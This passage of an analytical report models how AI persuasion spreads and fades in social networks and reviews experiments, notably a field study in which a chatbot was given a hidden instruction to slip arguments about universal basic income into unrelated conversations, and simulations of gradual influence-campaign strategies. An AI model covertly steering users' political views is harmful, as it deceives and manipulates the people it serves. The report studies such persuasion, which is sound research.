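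λ may be smaller in a second conversation. If facts account for most of the persuasion, a model that made 37 claims in the first conversation may have already made its strongest ones. The people who remain unconvinced may also be the hardest to persuade. But a second conversation could answer objections that occurred to the person after the first, or remind them of arguments they had forgotten.

Whether λ stays constant over repeated conversations makes a large difference to a long campaign. If an influencer contacts everyone ten times and λ stays at 0.2, it closes 89% of the gap between their opinions and its target. If λ halves with each conversation, it closes 35%, and if only the first conversation has an effect, it closes 20% (own calculation). All three cases start with the same shift of 10 points for someone at 50, so an experiment with a single conversation can't distinguish them.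 A direct test would randomly assign people to none, one or two conversations on the same issue and check whether the second moves them 80% as far as the first, as it would if λ stayed at 0.2.

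## How often persuasion happens in ordinary chatbot use

In the experiments that give values for λ, researchers pay people to discuss the issue, so the conversation is guaranteed. People use an ordinary assistant for tasks like planning trips or writing emails, and may never discuss the issue with it. Its coverage S and duration k therefore depend on how often users give it an opportunity to argue for something. In a field experiment in the summer of 2026, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Kalla measured how often this happens.

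### An assistant with a hidden instruction

The researchers built a chatbot with web search, file upload and a voice mode, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 people enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand (own calculation). For the first four weeks, everyone used the same ordinary assistant. The researchers paid them to complete weekly tasks with it so that they would get used to it and trust it.

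They then randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups for eight weeks. One group of 1,422 people got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. For the few who had no view, the direction was random. The other two groups kept the ordinary assistant. At the end, 632 of these people had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

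The assistant's hidden instruction was to add one or two sentences for or against UBI, at most once per conversation and only when the conversation touched on jobs, taxes, automation, poverty or similar topics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla chose UBI to make persuasion easy, since few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday questions. They also paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

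### How many people the argument reached

The people with the covert assistant had 92,308 conversations, or about 65 each. The assistant mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of them, and 60% of the group had at least one such conversation. People averaged 3.0 of these conversations when the assistant was supposed to argue for UBI and 1.8 when it was supposed to argue against it.

These figures count every mention of UBI, including neutral ones. The assistant argued for its assigned side in only 1.2 conversations per person on average, and 44% of the group had at least one such conversation.

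Most conversations gave the assistant no opening to bring up UBI. A classifier found an opening in about 18 of each person's conversations, and the assistant mentioned UBI in only 11% of those. After five weeks, it had reached a third of the group. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which nearly doubled that share over the remaining three weeks. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% of the group would have taken 11 more weeks.

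Other political topics would have offered even fewer chances to persuade. The war in Iran came up in 0.7% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems and 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work.

### How far opinions moved

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
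| Average effect, in points on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a UBI of $1,500 a month, in percentage points towards the side argued | 1 | 21 |
| Words in sentences naming UBI, median per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly 0 to 0.069 standard deviations.

The average includes everyone in the covert group, even people who never saw an argument about UBI. Among those who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only the people who had such a conversation because of it, their opinions moved by about twice the average, or 0.068 standard deviations. That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

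### Coverage, intensity and duration in the experiment

In this group, 44% of people read at least one argument for the assigned side, so the covert assistant's coverage was S = 0.44 if the participants had equal social influence. S would be much smaller in the whole population, because only some people use any given assistant. In three surveys in March and April 2026, Epoch AI found that between 3.0% and 4.4% of US adults had used Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in the past week.

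The window lasted eight weeks, but the people reached had only about 2.7 persuasive conversations each (own calculation). So the number of contacts, k, can be small even if the influencer is present every day.

Both kinds of persuasion opposed people's existing views, so most people started between 2 and 4 points from the advocated position on the five-point scale. The open conversation therefore had a λ between 0.12 and 0.25, similar to the values in other experiments. Together, the covert contacts closed between 2% and 5% of the gap to the advocated position for the people they reached. If the effects add up without fading, one covert contact had a λ of 0.01 to 0.02, about a fourteenth of the open conversation's (own calculation).

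A longer window increases coverage as well as duration here, because some people don't give the assistant an opening until the sixth or seventh week. Zhuang and colleagues treat S and k as separate choices, and their influencer contacts the same people every time. An assistant that must wait for openings reaches different people in different weeks and can't choose which ones.

### More contacts without a larger effect

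In the model, people's opinions move almost in proportion to the number of contacts when λ is as small as 0.01 or 0.02. To test whether more contacts had a larger effect, the researchers replayed each participant's conversations from the first four weeks with the hidden instruction added, to see how often the assistant would have raised UBI. They then divided participants into thirds by this predicted rate.

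Over the eight weeks, the top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, 2.4 times the bottom third's 0.78. Yet the effect was no larger among people with more predicted openings. The weekly surveys also showed no build-up over time. In the seven weeks with a survey, the estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, and none was distinguishable from zero.

The test was too weak to show that this result contradicts the model, though it appears to. An effect of 0.034 from an average of 1.2 conversations is about 0.028 per conversation, so the model predicts a difference of about 0.03 between the top and bottom thirds. The standard error of that difference, a measure of how far chance alone typically shifts it, is about 0.044. The researchers would have needed about sixteen times as many participants to detect the predicted difference reliably (own calculation).

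The weekly surveys had the same problem. If the effect had grown evenly to 0.034 over eight weeks, it would have been 0.017 halfway through, no larger than the standard error of a weekly estimate (own calculation). The weekly surveys also asked only one of the final survey's three questions about UBI.

The researchers assigned the hidden instruction at random, but people determined their own number of openings through what they chose to discuss. Those who often discuss jobs and taxes may have firmer views on UBI, which could hide the effect of additional contacts.

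One comparison does point in the direction the model predicts. People who heard the assistant argue for UBI heard about it more often than those who heard it argue against UBI, and their opinions moved further, by 0.057 standard deviations compared with 0.022. They weren't easier to persuade in general, since the open conversation moved them less than it moved the others. But the difference between the two groups is only about as large as its standard error (own calculation), so it could easily be due to chance.

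### Weak contacts or fading effects

The low power of these tests explains why no dose effect appeared, but not why the covert effect was so small. The models were persuasive enough. In a test before the launch, a single open conversation about UBI moved people by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, which participants could also choose. When the researchers paid people to discuss social media on the platform, a similar hidden instruction also moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations.

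A passing mention is a much weaker contact than a conversation devoted to the issue. The covert assistant made its point briefly in a reply about something else, and when it argued against universal basic income, it often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. In the open conversation, the assistant could answer objections and add evidence.

The difference in length explains only part of the gap. The people reached had about 2.7 contacts of 54 words each, so they read roughly 150 words about UBI. That is 70% as many as in the open conversation, but their opinions moved only a fifth as far (own calculation). The comparison is rough because it counts only sentences that name UBI, and a longer argument probably contains more supporting sentences that don't.

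Fading could also explain part of the difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas most covert contacts were days or weeks old by the final survey. If the effect of each contact soon fades, the effects of repeated contacts never build up, and the average stays low however long the window is.

To examine this, the researchers looked at people who had given the assistant a chance to persuade them shortly before the survey. They chose this analysis after seeing the results.

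| Time from latest opening to survey | Respondents | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 289 | 0.122 |
| Within 24 hours | 623 | 0.099 |
| Within 7 days | 1,834 | 0.059 |
| All respondents | 2,566 | 0.034 |

Among people in the 24-hour group who had at least one persuasive conversation during the experiment, the estimated effect is 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. Fading would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because people's own choice of topics determined their group. Those who talked about money or work just before the survey may differ from the rest in other ways.

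Another problem with the 24-hour result is that the assistant mentioned UBI in only about one opening in nine, so most openings did not lead to a contact. If that rate also held on the last day and most people had one opening, only about a ninth of this group had just read something about UBI. To raise the group's average from 0.034 to 0.099, those people would have had to move about 0.6 standard deviations further than the rest, which is more than people moved after the open conversation (own calculation). So fresh contacts are unlikely to explain the whole difference, and some of it is probably chance.

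Weak contacts are the best supported of these explanations, because even the 24-hour estimate, which leaves little time for fading, is well below the estimate for the open conversation.

### What the users noticed

Although the assistant rarely mentioned UBI, some people became suspicious. Compared with users of the ordinary assistant, the covert group agreed more strongly that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were also less willing to recommend it and to keep using it, both by 0.11 standard deviations. Measured in standard deviations, the hidden instruction reduced people's willingness to keep using the assistant about three times as much as it changed their views on UBI (own calculation).

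Participants' trust in the assistant and the number of messages they sent didn't change detectably. But the researchers paid participants to use it, whereas an ordinary company's users can leave at any time. On the other hand, participants knew from the start that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users.

Arguing more forcefully would raise λ but also make the persuasion easier to notice. When people rated whether the assistant was trying to persuade them, the openly persuasive chat scored 1.55 standard deviations higher than the chat about autumn. The researchers also took 437 opening messages from the covert conversations and generated new replies using the instruction to persuade openly. A model trained to predict which replies users prefer scored the covert reply higher in 67% of cases. An influencer that pushes harder may therefore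 lose users, which lowers S and shortens the window.

Outsiders could detect such an instruction too, because it can only work through what the assistant writes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla suggest that independent auditors regularly send chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers become more political.

### How often people raise politics themselves

Users sometimes bring up politics with an assistant themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in a sample of 250,000 US conversations with Claude from a single week in September, 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, or about 25 conversations (own calculation), the user asked whom or what to vote for.

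These figures are shares of conversations, and the share of people who raise a topic at least once is larger. If users had 65 conversations in eight weeks, as in the field experiment, there would be about one election conversation for every three users (own calculation), and those conversations would probably be concentrated among a few users. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla expect the people who raise politics to be the most politically engaged, whose views are usually the hardest to change.

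Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics. More than 5% were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in September. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding in contests with little publicity, such as judicial races and ballot measures.

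Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* finds the same pattern on a smaller scale. Under a narrower definition, politics made up about half a percent of US conversations in April and May 2026, the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of these political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The political share rose by about 20% in states that held a primary in May, compared with states that voted later.

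These chances to persuade people therefore come at a useful time for an influencer who wants to affect an election. The effect of contacts on the last day can't spread far through the network, but it only has to last until people vote.

### What it costs to get a conversation

A campaign without its own assistant has to persuade people to start a chat. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of recruiting people and compared the costs with those of an unskippable YouTube video ad. They assumed that a conversation raises support for a policy by 5 percentage points in the longer run, roughly the effect they had measured about a month after the conversations in one of their experiments.

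| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Paid participants on the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, so with the unpaid advertisement, nearly 99% of the money went towards getting someone to start talking (own calculation).

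The chatbot looks cheaper than the advertisement because Chen and colleagues assumed that a conversation works as well in real life as in their experiment, while a video keeps only 1% of its experimental effect. This was the lowest estimate among the 12 experts they asked. The median estimate was 14%, which would reduce the cost of the YouTube advertisement to about $7 per persuaded voter (own calculation), far less than any of the chatbot methods.

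In the 2025 experiments, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos, but the newer models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 did better. If the lasting effect of a conversation doubled, the cost per persuaded voter would halve.

Reaching enough people is a harder problem. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the $1 reward, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 additional supporters. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 additional supporters.

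### Is attention the limit?

These results support Simon's argument that in AI persuasion, getting someone's attention is harder than changing their mind in a conversation. Tadepalli adds that people in experiments have volunteered to read long, detailed arguments, which suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. In the 2026 midterms, one campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed in the exchange for an hour or more. An hour is a demanding threshold, though, since the median conversation in the experiments with debaters took 14 minutes.

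Attention matters so much in the model because coverage can grow far more than intensity. If an AI already has λ = 0.28, as in the experiments with debaters, better arguments can multiply its effect by at most 3.6, because λ can't exceed 1. If only 1.7% of the targeted people reply, getting everyone to reply would multiply the effect by 59 (own calculation).

Tadepalli also points to the election results. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because advertisements aren't conversations and an effect of a point or less could easily be hidden by a polling error that large.

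Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla reply that effects as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. Their estimate for the covert assistant is 1 percentage point, with an uncertainty range of −1.6 to 3.7. If that estimate is correct, the assistant would change the margin between two sides by 2 points if every voter used it, by 1 point if half did, and by 0.08 points if 4% did (own calculation). A company with a very popular assistant could therefore decide some close contests, but a company with few users could do so only if the vote were almost exactly tied. The researchers expect smaller effects when the issue is more polarised or the election more prominent.

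Openings for persuasion may also become more frequent as people get used to asking AI for political information. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that election-related activity made up just over 1% of use in the weeks before that year's US election. This figure covers all of Anthropic's products over several weeks, so it can't be compared directly with the 5% on Election Day in 2026. However, the company says that more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any earlier US election.

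The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Californian voter who turned to Claude because he felt overwhelmed by having to research 61 candidates. Such a voter raises the topic himself and wants a detailed answer, so the assistant doesn't need to slip in a passing remark. Campaign strategists have noticed this too, and are publishing more material online in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points, hoping for more favourable answers. If this works, a campaign can reach voters through an assistant it doesn't control, without paying for each conversation.

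## What remains after the campaign ends

In the plain DeGroot model, the effect of a campaign never fades. Follow-up studies, however, usually find that people persuaded by an AI have returned part of the way to their old views. The Friedkin–Johnsen model allows for this partial return by pulling people back towards their anchors, or standing opinions, in every round.

### How anchors wear an effect away

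In each round, people first average the opinions they listen to, as before, and then move part of the way back to their anchors:

p(t+1) = θTp(t) + (1 − θ)u

The list u holds everyone's anchors. Openness, θ, is the weight a person puts on the round's average, and the remaining 1 − θ is the weight on the anchor. When θ = 1, the anchors have no effect and the model is the same as DeGroot's. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, compare the two models and note that the one with anchors doesn't usually end in consensus.

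To find out what a campaign leaves behind, imagine two copies of the same group, only one of which the influencer has contacted. Let d(t) be the difference between their opinions after t rounds, which is the excess due to the campaign. Both copies have the same anchors, so the term (1 − θ)u cancels in the subtraction and leaves d(t+1) = θTd(t). Taking the average weighted by social influence, and using sT = s, gives

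s·d(t+1) = θ s·(Td(t)) = θ s·d(t).

The influence-weighted excess therefore shrinks by the factor θ in every round, so a fraction θʳ of it is left after r rounds. The largest excess in the group also shrinks every round, because averaging can't raise it and the anchor then reduces it. If the campaign leaves the anchors unchanged, its effect on everyone eventually disappears (own calculation).

The next table shows how opinions in the chain of three change after one contact with the middle person, with λ = 0.4 and all anchors at 0 (own calculation).

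| Rounds since the contact | Excess without anchors | Excess with θ = 0.9 | Excess with θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.118 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.070 | 0.0002 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.024 | almost 0 |

The excess has a half-life of ln(1/2) ÷ ln θ rounds, which is 6.6 rounds for θ = 0.9 and 1 round for θ = 0.5. A longer campaign leaves a larger excess, but that excess shrinks at the same rate. Even if the influencer has brought everybody to its own opinion, with θ = 0.9 only 1% of the excess is left 44 rounds after it leaves (own calculation).

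Anchors also change the advice on timing. Without them, an early contact with the middle person of the chain adds 1.5 units to the group's total for each unit it moves that person's opinion, compared with 1 unit for a contact in the last round before a deadline. With θ = 0.9, the early contact adds 1.35 units one round before the deadline, 1.09 three rounds before and 0.98 four rounds before (own calculation). Contacting the middle person early is therefore still worthwhile, but only up to three rounds before the deadline.

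The derivation assumes that everyone has the same openness, θ. If openness differs, the people with the firmest anchors have the most influence on final opinions. For example, if only person 3 in the chain has an anchor, it has the same effect as a stubborn agent, and all three people's opinions end up at that anchor, even if the influencer never contacted person 3 (own calculation).

### When the campaign moves the anchors

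An argument may also change the standing opinion to which a person returns. Suppose the campaign moves the anchors by the amounts in a list v. The excess then follows d(t+1) = θTd(t) + (1 − θ)v, and its influence-weighted average settles at the value that one more round leaves unchanged. Calling that value e, we need e = θe + (1 − θ)s·v, so

e = s·v.

The campaign's lasting effect equals the influence-weighted average of the changes in the anchors, whatever the value of θ (own calculation). The short-lived part of the campaign's effect contributes nothing to this average.

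Openness still determines how the lasting effect is divided among the three people. If the influencer moves both the opinion and the anchor of person 1 by 0.4, the weighted average rises by 0.1 and stays there. With θ = 0.9, the three people end 0.146, 0.090 and 0.074 above their old positions. With θ = 0.5, they end 0.283, 0.050 and 0.017 above, so person 1 keeps most of the change. If person 1's opinion moves by 0.4 but the anchor moves by only 0.1, the weighted average first rises by 0.1, then falls back to 0.025 above its old level (own calculation).

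In *Optimal Multiphase Investment Strategies for Influencing Opinions in a Social Network*, the opinions people settle on in one phase of a campaign become their anchors for the next. A contact in the first phase therefore also affects later opinions, and its value depends on whether the people it reaches, directly or through others, will keep their new opinions and influence others in turn. The paper calls its measure of this value "two-phase Katz centrality."

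Under this rule, a temporary campaign can have a permanent effect again, because each phase acts like one slow round of DeGroot averaging. In the chain with θ = 0.5, raising person 1's anchor by 0.4 leaves the three people 0.283, 0.050 and 0.017 above their old positions at the end of the first phase. If those opinions become the new anchors and the campaign stops, the three people are 0.214, 0.075 and 0.036 above their old positions after the next phase. After many phases, all three are 0.1 above, as in the plain model (own calculation).

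The paper's version is slightly less favourable to the campaign, because people reserve some weight for campaigners even when none is active, and that weight pulls them towards a neutral 0. If people put 0.5 on current opinions, 0.4 on their anchor and 0.1 on campaigners, each quiet phase shrinks the influence-weighted average to 80% of its previous value (own calculation).

Language models that talk to one another seem to have a different kind of anchor, an opinion specific to the model and the topic that is separate from the one researchers assign at the start. Probine and colleagues simulated discussions among models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, converted the posts into numbers and tested which mechanisms explained the changes in opinion. Including a pull towards this built-in opinion reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. After a temporary push, the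 opinions of such agents would probably drift back towards the built-in one.

For people, the model leaves open how far anchors follow opinions, and only follow-up surveys can answer that.

### What surveys find after a few weeks

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants a month after the first of their 2025 experiments. Among those who had talked to GPT-4o and answered both surveys, 36% of the immediate effect remained for people whose conversations were drawn from a set of ten issues, and 42% for people whose conversations were drawn from a much wider range.

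The shifts in voters' opinions of candidates faded about as much. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, reports that roughly one-third of the effect was left after a month. In the US experiment, Harris voters had moved almost 4 points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris, according to Science News. If a third of the shift remained in each group, the remaining shifts would be about 1.3 and 0.8 points (own calculation).

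An older experiment found no such fading. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a chatbot argue with people against a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. Later trials support the immediate effect. A review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg, cited by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, puts the average reduction at 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials, but that average doesn't measure how long the reduction lasts. Conspiracy beliefs may differ from policy opinions because they depend more on particular factual claims, and a person who has learned that such a claim is false may have no old view to return to.

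Several smaller studies retested people after two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), one group talked to a model that favoured moral rules and another to a model that favoured good consequences. The first group's shift towards rules partly faded, but they still favoured rules more than they had at the start. The second group's shift towards consequences didn't fade detectably. These comparisons included only 60 and 64 people, so moderate fading would have been hard to detect. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), with about 50 people, also found an effect on moral judgements after two weeks.

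*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) measured how ready 400 participants were to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was 0.187 points both right after the conversation and two weeks later. But the confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.09 to 0.09, so the true effect could have shrunk by almost half (own calculation). Two weeks is also too short to rule out the fading that other experiments found after a month.

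### One effect in seven surveys

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla followed a single effect for longer. Before their main experiment on universal basic income (UBI), they tested hidden instructions on another topic. For about a week in July 2026, they randomly assigned 4,423 people to two versions of the assistant. If social media came up, one version argued that it was good for mental health, and the other gave a balanced account. The researchers paid participants to discuss the topic, so these conversations were closer to ordinary persuasion experiments than to the passing remarks about UBI.

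People with the one-sided assistant moved 0.168 standard deviations towards its position, relative to the other group. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101. If the effect shrinks by the same fraction every week, its half-life is

3 × ln 2 ÷ ln(0.168 ÷ 0.101) ≈ 4.1 weeks.

In the model with anchors, that corresponds to θ = 0.84 if one round takes a week (own calculation).

These two measurements can't show whether the effect will keep fading. The first gives the starting level, so only the second is left to determine both how quickly the effect fades and how much of it is permanent. The measurements fit an effect that fades completely with a half-life of four weeks, but they also fit one where about a third is permanent and the rest fades with a half-life of two weeks.

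The later surveys might have settled the matter. The next table compares them with both possibilities, and its last two columns are this report's own calculations. All the measurements are on the same scale, so the first is 0.173 instead of 0.168.

| Weeks since the first survey | Measured effect | Everything halves every 4 weeks | 0.06 is permanent and the rest halves every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
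| 0 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.103 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.073 | 0.080 |
| 6 | 0.067 | 0.061 | 0.074 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.051 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| about 9 | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.065 |

Each measurement has a standard error of about 0.04, and both curves stay within that distance of every one. They would separate only later: after a year, the first predicts almost zero, while the second still predicts 0.06.

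Even the early decline is uncertain. The effect fell by 0.072 in the first three weeks, with a standard error of 0.038, so the data are barely compatible with no fading. The comparison group also received a balanced account rather than no message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla hadn't registered the analysis in advance.

The effect was steadier on one of the five questions. Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful was 0.19 standard deviations lower at first, 0.08 to 0.11 lower in the next five surveys, and 0.07 lower in the last. Agreement that heavy use harms young people's mental health was 0.18 lower at first but only 0.03 lower by the end. This fits the idea that a belief about the evidence lasts longer than a judgement based on it, though the errors are again too large to be sure.

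The researchers had also planned to ask about UBI again four weeks after the main experiment. They cancelled that survey because the covert effect was very small, so nobody knows how long the much larger effect of their open conversation lasted.

### Ten months later

The longest follow-up comes from the experiments with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants about the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations (about ten months for most). The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

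This remainder is surprisingly large compared with the one-month results. An effect that halves every three weeks, roughly the rate in the 2025 experiment, would have fallen from 12.9 points to less than a thousandth of a point after ten months. The ten-month result implies a half-life of about 15 weeks, which would leave 82% of the effect after one month instead of about 40% (own calculation). The two experiments used different models and sets of issues, but these differences alone seem unlikely to have made one effect last five times as long as the other. More likely, the effect fades quickly at first and slowly afterwards.

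Anchors that moved a little would produce this pattern. If they moved by 14% of the immediate shift, and the rest of the shift halved every 2.4 weeks, 38% would be left after one month and 14% after ten months. The pattern could also arise if people differ in how quickly they return to their old views. If three quarters of the total effect halves every two weeks and the other quarter halves every year, 40% is left after one month and 14% after ten months, but eventually nothing remains (own calculation). A survey after two or three years could distinguish these cases.

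Either way, the lasting effect of one conversation is much smaller than the immediate one. If someone starts at 50 and talks to an AI arguing for 100, a 12.9-point shift corresponds to λ = 0.26 and a 1.9-point shift to λ = 0.04 (own calculation).

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that a shift still present months later is unlikely to have been a polite answer to the researchers, which was one of the doubts about the immediate results. They also see evidence against their earlier suggestion that the AI's long, rapid messages might leave people little time to think of objections. People tend to drop opinions they adopted without much thought, but the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders', with 14% left against 5%.

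The effect on behaviour didn't last. About four and a half months after the conversations about Save the Children, participants received another £1 and could again give some of it to the charity. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. These follow-ups weren't in the study's original plan, but people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human were equally likely to answer the opinion survey.

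### Fading or spreading

The respondents in all of these surveys were the people who took part in the conversations. In the DeGroot model, those people can lose most of the shift in their opinion, as person 1 in the chain did, even though the effect on the whole network doesn't fade. In a large network, a contacted person of average influence eventually keeps almost none of the shift.

A drop to 40% after a month could therefore mean that participants returned to their anchors, that they passed part of the change on to friends, or both. If they only returned to their anchors, the campaign has lost 60% of its effect, but if they only passed the change on, it has lost nothing, because that 60% is now among friends whom a survey of the participants doesn't cover.

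Telling them apart would require surveying the friends. If a participant moves by 9.4 points and 60% of that is split evenly among ten friends with the same influence as the participant, each friend moves by about 0.6 points (own calculation). Only a very large experiment could detect a change that small.

### When people ignore distant opinions

Both the DeGroot model and the version with anchors assume that every opinion a person listens to influences them, however extreme it is. Under bounded confidence, people ignore opinions too far from their own. In Chen and Zaman's *Optimizing Influence Campaigns* (2025), a person moves towards another opinion in proportion to its distance from their own, but only if that distance is at most a limit ε.

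A temporary push may have no effect if people ignore opinions that differ from their own by more than a threshold ε. With ε = 0.25, an influencer at 1 can move someone at 0.8 but not someone at 0.7, no matter how often the influencer repeats the message. The influencer can reach the second person only through people whose opinions lie in between, or by taking a more moderate position.

A push can also leave a permanent split. Suppose everyone in the chain starts at 0 and applies the 0.25 limit to the other two people but not to the influencer, perhaps because it is an assistant they trust. If one contact moves the middle person to 0.2, the others still listen, and all three settle at 0.1. If the contact moves that person to 0.4, the distance exceeds the limit and the three stop influencing each other. The middle person then stays at 0.4 and the other two at 0 (own calculation).

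The reverse can also happen. Two equally influential camps at 0.3 and 0.7 ignore each other if ε = 0.25. If an influencer moves the first camp to 0.5 and then leaves, the camps are close enough to influence each other, and both may settle at 0.6 (own calculation). The first camp would then end up more favourable than the influencer had made it, and the second less favourable than it was at the start.

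Experiments with AI give little sign of such a limit inside a conversation. In the experiments with debaters, 48% of people who initially opposed the position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. People who disagreed also moved further than average in the 2025 experiments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found signs of a weaker effect on people with stronger views about UBI, but the result depended on whether they included people who started out neutral. But paid participants can't easily walk away from an argument. Outside an experiment, people may apply the limit when they decide whom to talk to.

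Tarantino, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *Static and Dynamic Strategies for Influencing Opinions in Social Networks*, simulated the effect of a few persistent agents under bounded confidence. Their main networks had 1,000 people with an average of 20 contacts each, grouped into communities. Opinions started evenly spread between 0 and 1, and each person had their own confidence limit between 0.05 and 0.25. Without interference, opinions usually settled into two or three camps. Tarantino and colleagues then turned between 0.1% and 2% of the people into stubborn agents and ran 50 simulations on each of 20 networks.

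In the static strategy, the agents held opinion 1 throughout. They quickly drew in about 30% of the population, mostly people who already leaned their way. The rest of the network was then outside those people's range, and opinions near 0 stayed almost as they would have been without the agents. When there were few agents, well-placed ones brought the average opinion to about 0.65 and poorly placed ones to about 0.55. Adding more agents helped less and less, and beyond 1% of the population, adding more of the best-placed ones had almost no further effect.

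In the dynamic strategy, the agents began at 0.5 and moved towards 1 in steps of 0.1. People with middling opinions followed them and drew along others who would have ignored an agent at 1. A single well-placed agent among 1,000 people brought at least 85% of them to within 0.05 of its final opinion.

Placing more agents in prominent positions made this strategy somewhat less effective. They gathered a large part of the population at 0.5 so quickly that people further away were no longer influenced by it. Randomly placed agents worked more slowly and isolated fewer people, so an influencer with enough agents didn't need to know the network's structure.

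Chen and Zaman reach a similar recommendation using optimal control, a method for choosing the best action at every moment. Their agent posts content close to its targets' current opinions and shifts the content as those opinions move. They also wrote prompts that get ChatGPT to turn a numerical position into a social media post, so a campaign could automate this gradual sequence of messages.

A short window handicaps the gradual strategy much more than the static one. Tarantino and colleagues ran their simulations for up to 10,000 rounds, divided into six equal periods, one for each position. The agents therefore didn't reach 1 until about round 8,300, and halfway through they had only reached 0.7 (own calculation). Tarantino and colleagues recommend the static strategy when time is limited.

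The simulations never remove the agents, so they don't show what happens after a campaign. For the gradual strategy, the update rule suggests that most people would stay close to 1 without the agents, because once nearly everyone is there, people have few other opinions within their range. If they were also anchored to their old opinions, they would start to drift back as soon as the agents left.

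## Whether persuaded people persuade others

A temporary campaign can affect people it never contacted only if the people it did contact pass their new opinions on. In the DeGroot model they always do, because the model assumes that people move towards the average of the opinions around them, and that they give a friend's opinion the same weight whether the friend has held it for years or got it from a chatbot yesterday. Researchers have tested the first assumption many times, but there is much less evidence about the second.

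### How well averaging describes people

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested averaging on estimates such as the number of candies in a jar or the calories in a meal. They placed 1,040 people in online networks of 40. In half of the networks everyone had four neighbours, and in the other half 39 people were linked only to one person at the centre. Participants first answered alone. Then, in each of two rounds, they saw the average of their neighbours' answers and could revise their own. Participants earned more money for more accurate answers.

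In both revisions, more than 80% of the new answers lay between the person's previous answer and the neighbours' average, as the model requires. The rest moved away from the average or past it. The answers in between covered 37% of the distance to the average in the first revision and 26% in the second (own calculation from the reported weights). The model keeps the weights in T the same in every round, so the smaller second step departs from it.

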